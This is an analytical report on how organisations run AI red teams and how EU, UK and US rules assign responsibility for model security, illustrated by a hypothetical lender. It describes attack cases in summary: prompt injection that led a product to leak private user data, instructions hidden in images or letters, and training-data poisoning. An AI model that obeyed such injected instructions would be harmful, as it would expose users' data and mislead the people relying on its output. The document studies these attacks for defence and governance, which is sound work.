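A company could test its models by appointing a red team to attack them, while a blue team defends. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. A red team is responsible for attacking the models but often lacks the authority or budget to have them repaired. Its usefulness therefore depends heavily on what the company does when an attack succeeds.

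Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on this in *Organization Matters*. They interviewed 17 people in China about red teaming for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video. They recruited people on LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and through participants' referrals, and revised their questions after two interviews. Of the 15 people in the main study, six worked at technology companies, two at firms that test other organisations' systems, two on government projects and five at universities. More than half had done this work for less than a year.

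Ren and colleagues describe three ways organisations weaken their red teams. Under "resistance", the organisation refuses to make a change that a finding requires. Under "mediocracy", it fixes only the worst problems, enough to stay out of trouble with regulators. Under "inertia", habits and close relationships keep the red team from finding much.

### When the attack succeeds

In the clearest case of resistance, a tester from an outside firm said his team had broken into weather prediction software and paused the sensors linked to the AI. The team also produced false disaster reports with some entertaining details, and the leaders at first thought they could use these to promote the product on social media. Later the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. The weakness was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could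 not repair it.

Ren and colleagues attribute the anger to "leadership" in one place and to clients in another, so it isn't clear whether those who stopped the test would have had to pay for the repair or feared losing a customer. If the sensors were in live use, those people may also have had a better reason than pride for stopping it.

Another tester from an outside firm got a hint from his boss, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Red teams also tended to be small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Even after breaking a system, an intern is poorly placed to insist that a senior engineer rebuild it.

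Late testing makes these conflicts worse. Eleven participants said red teaming began after the software was built, and four said it began just before release. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) also describes industry red teaming as competing for time and attention within release cycles.

Suppose the lender is building a new credit model, and somebody notices that brokers could exploit the stated purpose of the loan. If the data scientist is still choosing which facts to include, she can drop that one and lose a day. If launch is a week away, she would have to retrain the model and repeat her tests, and the product manager would have to tell 90 brokers about a delay. Several people would then have a reason to dispute the finding.

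A tester of a virtual try-on app for clothes and makeup described a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The app's early results fell short of Apple's App Store standards. Those standards may have had little to do with attackers, but a director can't easily overrule a finding when another company can keep the product off the market.

### Testing to a list

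Mediocracy is easiest to see in tests based on lists of banned words. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received between four and five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people each monitored a share of a similar list and discussed nothing beyond it. A list makes the work quick and easy to check, but a chatbot can give dangerous advice without using any banned words.

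A red teamer at an e-commerce company said it did the minimum because violations were common, so regulators were unlikely to single it out, and because the safest company would sacrifice customer experience. On compliance, she said, "we'll aim to be the second least". The lender in the previous section made a similar cost calculation, but it weighed the chance of an attack rather than a penalty.

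By contrast, a team testing an AI system for psychological therapy arranged for a counsellor to see users who showed signs of distress during the tests. The team considered this its duty.

### Attackers who know the defenders too well

A university researcher in the study warned that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in the training, so they fall into the same trap as the defenders. The expert who tested the government chatbot described a different form of inertia. A manager had told the team to use its imagination, assuming the engineers had already fixed any attack documented online. If nobody checks that assumption, the easiest attacks go untested. The lender's red team, following this advice, would skip changing the loan's purpose as too obvious, even though a broker would try that. Neither participant worked for a company, so the evidence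 for inertia in companies is weaker than the evidence for resistance.

At some companies, the same people attacked and defended the systems. One participant planned the tests, ran the attacks, wrote the report and suggested improvements to other departments. Someone who understands an attack can often see how to stop it, but testers have little incentive to break defences they designed themselves.

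### Whom the tests protect

Ren and colleagues asked participants whom they were trying to protect and got vague, inconsistent answers, such as people who easily believe others, teenagers and "only consumers". Few participants had used any research on the product's users. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or reuse collections of test prompts. They similarly found that the practitioners' ideas of risk tended to leave out the context, the type of interaction and the specific user.

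The lender's red team would have to know whether it is protecting the lender from bad loans or honest applicants from wrongful refusals. If it only counts bad loans that get through, it will miss a broker who poisons the training data so the model rejects a rival's customers. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), the type of risk named in the instructions affects what testers find about as much as the choice of model does. Rewriting the instructions costs almost nothing, so a company should probably try that before hiring more testers.

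Automation had not solved these problems. Eleven of the 15 participants had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. A few used AI for narrower tasks. The tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win used ChatGPT to rewrite misinformation in many versions, so his team had enough material for its attacks. His colleagues adopted the method, and he said the red team eventually began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team.

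### How far the interviews reach

All these accounts come from China, and some of the practices, such as the government's word lists, may be specific to that country. The accounts are also mostly from young men. The main study included two women, and the participants' average age was 26. The researchers excluded people whose work did not involve harm to users, including two who tested AI systems in textile manufacturing. Most of the work described concerns harmful content such as pornography and misinformation, and much less of it concerns poisoning or model stealing.

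Ren and colleagues don't report how many participants experienced each dynamic, and each of the most striking stories comes from one person, whose managers might tell it differently. The interviews show that a company can have a red team and still suppress its findings, but not how often this happens.

### What Microsoft reports

Companies' own accounts are more positive. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's testers report that their team began in 2018, when it mainly looked for ordinary software flaws and evasion attacks. Between 2021 and October 2024, they carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Siva Kumar, who led the 2020 interviews with 28 organisations, co-wrote the paper.

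The testers start with the damage someone could do and work backwards to how they could do it. They also attack whole products. In one operation, they prompted the system in a less widely used language to discover the names of internal functions, then used prompt injection to make it write a script that called those functions. Running the script gave them private user data. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed this, because the damage came from what the model was connected to.

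Microsoft also has its red team only identify risks and leaves the fixes to the product teams, which have the resources to make them. For example, the red team found that a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used component. An attacker could upload a specially made file and possibly reach internal parts of the system. The product team updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

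This fault was real and was repaired, although a routine check for outdated software might also have caught it. It is the only one of the paper's five case studies that ends with a repair. The other four concern a model that obeyed harmful instructions written on an image, an automated telephone scam, a chatbot's replies to people in distress, and gender bias in generated pictures. Elsewhere in the paper, the testers describe repeated rounds of attack and repair on Microsoft's Phi-3 language models.

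The paper is a self-report, and it omits the most useful details: how many weaknesses the team found, what share the product teams fixed, and whether a finding ever delayed a launch. It doesn't mention any manager stopping a test, but employees writing under their company's name would be unlikely to report that. One of Ren and colleagues' participants, who could speak anonymously, thought that Microsoft emphasised security because it already led the market, whereas companies trying to catch up wanted only to avoid mistakes and keep their users. That is an outsider's opinion, but it is a good reason not to assume that a small lender's red team would work like Microsoft's.

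### Is it a performance?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed industry exercises and research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming involves. They concluded that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection, but acknowledged that companies may be using it effectively in private.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) make a stronger version of the charge in *Security practices in AI development*. They argue that red teaming has helped make companies' safety claims acceptable to the public and to governments, although no amount of testing can guarantee that the claims are true. Part of their argument comes from ordinary software. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no branches has $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) possible paths, so testers can try only a sample and have to make assumptions about the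 rest. Language models accept far more varied inputs than such a program. Spelda and Stritecky also object that the testers are often crowdworkers, who find the easiest faults, or experts mostly from universities and AI companies, and that no standard exists for reporting their findings.

Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" if the organisation doesn't track the problems it finds, rank them, deal with them and check that the fixes haven't caused new ones. They also think that testing a finished model misses the original purpose of red teaming, which was to question a plan before anyone carried it out. A red team could ask at the start whether the lender needs a language model to summarise letters.

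The lack of a guarantee is a weak objection to testing itself. Ordinary software tests can't cover every path either, but they still catch bugs every day. The weather system's flaw was real even though the leaders didn't want to hear about it, and Microsoft's outdated video component is now gone. Majumdar and colleagues themselves consider red teaming part of the solution. The objection is much stronger against companies that cite a clean result as proof of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says red teams can adapt their tests to a specific system, but warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly if the testers had little access or few resources.

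Whether a red-team exercise is useful may therefore depend little on the testers and mostly on how the company responds. Suppose the lender's red team gets 380 of 1,000 rejected applications approved. The exercise is useful if the lender then starts sending repeated applications to a loan officer, but it is only for show if the lender advertises a "red-teamed" credit model and changes nothing.

### Advocates inside the team

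Red teams usually come from outside the development team and get involved late. Mink and colleagues recommend security champions, who would already be on the team. If one of the lender's data scientists took this role, she could attend the meeting where the team chooses the model's inputs and object to including the loan's purpose.

The evidence for champions comes from ordinary software. Mink and colleagues cite two studies for the claim that champions make developers more aware of security, get them talking to the security team and encourage them to adopt protections. They call this "proven", which seems too strong because both studies are about how people in these roles see the work. One examined the motivations and strategies of privacy champions, and the other the perspective of application security experts. There is more measurable evidence in a survey of app developers. Fewer than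 a quarter of them had access to security experts, but involving such experts was a key factor in more frequent security updates. This is only an association, and companies that employ security experts probably care more about updates anyway.

The results may not carry over to machine learning. Many software developers in the earlier research already knew about common vulnerabilities and how to fix them, while most of Mink and colleagues' participants did not understand at least one of the basic concepts. A champion among them would first have to explain that models can be attacked. Mink and colleagues suggest that companies give volunteers opportunities to learn, and recognise and reward them. They also cite earlier work showing that security tasks are neglected over time unless someone explicitly assigns them, so a champion who has to fit the work between other projects will probably stop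 doing it.

Champions are also less independent than red teams. The lender's champion would share a manager and a launch date with the colleagues whose work she criticises. She can prevent mistakes early, but somebody else should attack the finished model.

### What makes the findings count

A red team's access limits what it can find. With only a broker's account, the lender's testers could discover that changing the purpose of a loan raises the score. They would need the training data and its sources to find the 300 false loan records, and a copy of the whole system, including the email function, to find out what a hidden instruction in a letter can do.

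Hiring outsiders doesn't make a red team independent. Both testers who described pressure to let the defenders win worked for outside firms, and a firm that embarrasses its client may not get another contract. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) proposes that the red team report directly to a committee of the board and have no financial interest in whether the project continues. Managers could correct factual errors but not delete or soften findings. The proposal still needs testing, and it wouldn't have helped in the weather case, where the leaders stopped the attack itself. The lender would also need to agree beforehand who may halt a test and for what reasons, such as danger to live systems.

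Someone must then have a duty to act. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticises AI red teams for often lacking explicit accountability mechanisms. It recommends that they adopt the mutual duties usual in cybersecurity, where testers stay within agreed limits and the host organisation protects those who act in good faith.

How much this obligation matters is easy to underestimate. Let $f$ be the share of serious weaknesses that the red team finds, $r$ the share of those findings that reach the people in charge undiluted, and $m$ the share of reported weaknesses that somebody repairs. The share of weaknesses removed is

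$$f \times r \times m$$

Suppose a red team finds 80% of a company's weaknesses and reports 75% of those, and the company repairs 50% of what is reported. The company then removes 30% of its weaknesses. If the red team found every weakness and the other two rates stayed the same, that share would rise to 37.5%. If the company instead repaired everything the existing team reports, it would rise to 60%.

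For each finding, the lender could require the product manager either to have it fixed by a set date, after which the red team repeats the attack, or to sign a statement that the lender accepts the risk.

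## Can standards and laws settle who is responsible?

The lender can make its product manager either fix each weakness or sign to accept the risk, but it can also drop that rule in a busy quarter. A legal requirement is harder to drop. To close the gaps that Mink and colleagues found, a law would have to name a responsible party, require someone to attack the model before release, and require the company to record which attacker it means to defend against.

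The most ambitious attempt so far is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, education and creditworthiness assessment among the Act's "high-risk" uses, so the lender's credit model seems to belong in that category.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and requires measures against them "where appropriate". The list helps because many practitioners don't know that these attacks exist.

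The duty falls on the provider, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. A provider is roughly a company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and a deployer is a company that uses one. The lender is both, and it can't pass the duty on to the developers of its framework.

The Act might not cover a very simple credit model. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system exclude some uses of logistic regression because they do little more than basic data processing. Nolte and colleagues instead count a system as AI if it infers its rules from data, but not if human experts wrote them. The lender's model learned its parameters from 200,000 loans, so on their reading the Act would cover it.

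Even then, Article 15 doesn't clearly cover the broker. It protects systems against "unauthorised third parties", and he has an account. The lender authorised him to submit applications but not to falsify them, so a court might well decide that he counts as unauthorised. A lender that wanted to save money could argue the opposite. The Act's separate requirement on errors and faults wouldn't cover him, since Nolte and colleagues read it as applying only to accidents.

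The Act also covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A broker who gets 200 bad loans approved mainly costs the lender money. If he poisons the data so that the model refuses 500 honest people, their rights may be at stake, and the lender left their losses out of its own calculation. Article 15 could therefore help most where the lender has the least reason to act on its own.

A separate article requires providers to test a high-risk system before release, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The tests must also show that the system complies with Article 15, but the Act doesn't require the tester to behave like an attacker or set a maximum success rate for attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that some risk may remain. The lender could probably defend an attack success rate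 of 4%, but it would have more trouble defending 38% when a loan officer could cheaply stop many of those attacks. The system must also perform "consistently", but nobody has defined how much the rate may vary from one monthly retraining to the next.

Article 15 requires "technical and organisational measures" against accidental errors, but only technical solutions against attacks. This omission is the most important detail for the question of responsibility, because making one person responsible for checking the brokers' records would be an organisational measure. Nolte and colleagues point out that other EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity require both kinds, and they find it unclear whether providers must still take organisational measures against attacks. Deployers, however, must take both kinds of measures to ensure they use a system according to its instructions.

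Article 17 partly makes up for this. It requires providers to run a quality management system that sets out in writing the responsibilities of managers and other staff. That comes closer than anything else in the Act to naming an owner. But a financial institution already subject to EU rules on internal governance can satisfy most of Article 17 by following those rules, which probably weren't written with false loan records in mind.

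### A deadline that moved

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) still gave the same dates on 3 December 2026.

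One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. These technical documents spell out how to meet a legal requirement, and authorities presume that a company following them complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026 and may help companies assign responsibilities. The others were still in development, including any that would explain what "appropriate" cybersecurity is.

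Grosse and colleagues think their survey is relevant to the security assessments under the Act. Whoever writes the cybersecurity standard will have to decide what kind of attacker to assume. Most poisoning research assumes attackers who control far more of the data than a broker does. If the standard did the same, a defence could pass and still miss the broker's 300 records.

The Omnibus also keeps an exemption for older systems. If the lender's credit model is in use before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Monthly retraining changes the parameters but arguably not the design. Removing the loan's purpose from the inputs, which would make the model harder to fool, looks much more like a design change. A cautious legal department might therefore advise the data scientist to leave the model as it is.

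### Adversarial testing for the largest models

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explicitly requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing, and to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. The testers may come from inside or outside the company, according to the explanatory note in the European Commission's *Recital 114*. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

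The companies that train such models are also the most likely to have red teams already. Because the tests are for systemic risks, the lender's supplier could comply without checking whether a hidden instruction makes the model omit two missed payments. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission had not requested such a standard by October 2026.

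### Voluntary texts and a Californian law

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is more specific than the EU Act, but it is voluntary. It divides duties among developers (who create or adapt a model or system), system operators (who build it into their own infrastructure) and data custodians (who control the data's permissions and integrity). Under the code, developers and operators must analyse the threats to their systems, including poisoning and membership inference. Developers must have a system tested for security before they release it, and operators must test it again before they deploy it. The code recommends independent testers but doesn't require them.

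The European standards organisation ETSI based a technical specification on the code in 2025, and later a European standard, EN 304 223. Following the standard might help a company prepare for the AI Act, but it doesn't create a legal presumption that the company complies with the Act. The Commission requested the harmonised standards for high-risk systems from two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC.

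In the United States, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations document who is responsible for AI risks and evaluate how secure their systems are, but lets them choose the person and the tests. NIST's 2024 guidance on developing generative AI securely is more concrete and includes threat modelling, but it doesn't cover a credit model like the lender's.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the largest developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. They must publish how they protect the parameters of unreleased models against theft and tampering, and how they use outside assessors. The law doesn't require an independent audit or a named security officer, and it doesn't apply to companies like the lender.

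| Text | Binding | Responsible party | Test | Threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 for credit scoring | Provider | Required, but not explicitly by attacking | A list of attacks to address "where appropriate" |
| EU Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Adversarial testing | Systemic risks only |
| UK code and ETSI standard | No | Developer, system operator, data custodian | Security tests before release and before deployment | Required, including attacks on models |
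| NIST framework | No | Each organisation decides | Evaluation of security | No set form |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Large frontier developer | Developer describes its own | Catastrophic risks only |

The UK code does best on content, but a company can ignore it without penalty.

### The lender and its supplier

If the lender fine-tunes the rented language model, training it further on 5,000 of its own letters and summaries, it becomes a developer under the UK code, because developers include companies that adapt a model. It is also the system operator and the data custodian. All three roles have a duty to check training data, so here the duty falls on one company. But the lender's data engineer and data scientist can still each assume that the other is checking the brokers' records.

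Fine-tuning a general-purpose model on 5,000 letters wouldn't make the lender responsible for that model under the EU AI Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used for the original training, and the lender's fine-tuning needs only a tiny fraction of that. But a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its name on somebody else's system, modifying it substantially or repurposing it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

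Whether the summaries are a high-risk use is debatable. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, and the lender could argue that the model only prepares a decision for a loan officer to make. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance considers how much a system actually influences employment decisions, even where a human formally makes the final decision. By the same reasoning, a summary that gives a loan officer no reason to open the file could count as high-risk.

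If it does count, the lender needs the supplier's help. The Omnibus requires the original provider of a repurposed system to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. But a supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A standard contract clause might be enough, which would leave customers with high-risk uses without a right to that help.

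Another provision, which is harder to avoid, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model within it to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. The European Union has made breaches of both provisions punishable by fines. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. But the provision doesn't determine which company looks for backdoors, so the lender still has to negotiate that.

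| Task | EU Act | UK code | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the brokers' loan records | Lender | Lender, in three roles | Which employee does it |
| Attacking the credit model before release | Lender, if "appropriate" | Lender | What success rate is too high |
| Looking for backdoors in the language model | Depends on the contract | Supplier before release, lender before use | Who pays if both miss one |
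| Stopping hidden instructions in letters | Lender, if the summaries are high-risk | Supplier and lender | How they divide the work |
| Disclosing known weaknesses | Supplier, unless it has ruled out high-risk use | Supplier | How hard it must look for them |

The EU Act regulates whole systems, but Nolte and colleagues think providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. For the lender, that would mean one assessment of the credit model and another of the language model. Unless somebody also tests the two together, the lender could miss an applicant who fools both.

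### Security fields in model documentation

Companies could also record security information in documents many of them already know. Appel proposes a tenth section for model cards, with entries on risk, data sources, protection of the model, measures against stealing and inference, and security tests. The risk entry would cover how sensitive the data is, who has access and what an attacker could gain. Appel also proposes four questions for datasheets, which describe datasets instead of models. These include whether the dataset's purpose makes attacks more likely and whether anyone has attacked it before.

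The lender's card would state that brokers earn a commission, that each may send 100 queries a day, and that an attack on the model succeeded in 380 of 1,000 cases. A new data scientist could learn more from this than from an accuracy report. But the proposed section has no field for who must act on the attack result. A datasheet can also correctly name 90 brokers as the source of the loan records even if the training table has no column showing which broker supplied each record.

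Appel herself raises several objections to the proposal. Publishing the query limit could help an attacker, although the lender could keep its card internal. The people filling in the card may lack the information and leave gaps or write something false. Many practitioners don't use the existing cards, and a longer form won't change that.

The proposal is also untested. Appel suggests requiring the new documentation from only some of a company's employees, attacking both groups' models in the same way, and comparing how often the attacks succeed. That would be a good experiment, especially if the company assigned employees to the groups at random.

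### Paperwork or pressure

The usual objection to such rules is that companies will produce documents instead of improving security. One of Ren and colleagues' red teamers aimed to be "the second least" compliant company, and Article 15 leaves plenty of room for minimal compliance because it uses "appropriate" in its first sentence and "where appropriate" in its last.

On the other hand, outside demands do get people to learn. An engineer in Mink and colleagues' study took security courses to reassure big clients. Those clients had asked about data privacy, so that is what the engineer learned about. If a client had asked for the results of an evasion test, the engineer might have learned about evasion.

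A general legal duty seems to have less effect. For two years before Boenisch and colleagues ran their 2020 survey, EU data protection law had required companies to secure personal data. Yet practitioners who worked with data about individuals knew hardly more about attacks on models than the others did. This is weak evidence, because the law may not have applied to some of them. The Omnibus also relaxed the AI Act's own training duty. Companies now have to support their staff in developing AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

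No study has yet measured whether any of these laws or standards makes models harder to attack. Nobody can measure the effect of Article 15 until companies have to comply with it. Researchers could already compare companies that follow the UK code with those that don't, but the code is voluntary and careful companies are more likely to adopt it, so a simple comparison would make it look more effective than it is.

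The lender's own figures show when the objection would be right. The defence that protects a rival broker's customers costs 50,000 euros a year and saves the lender 20,000, so the lender declines it. Let $F$ be the fine for having no defence and $q$ the yearly chance that the authorities impose it. The defence then pays if

$$20{,}000 + qF > 50{,}000$$

If the fine is 1 million euros, a yearly chance of just over 3% of being fined is enough to make the defence worthwhile for the lender, since the defence costs a net 30,000 euros. But if a consultant's report for 5,000 euros would satisfy the inspector equally well, the lender would buy the report instead, however high the fine.

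The fine therefore works only if inspectors can tell whether a model is defended or only well documented. In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin will oversee AI systems in regulated financial services. Its inspectors could have the lender repeat its attack on 1,000 rejected applications while they watch.
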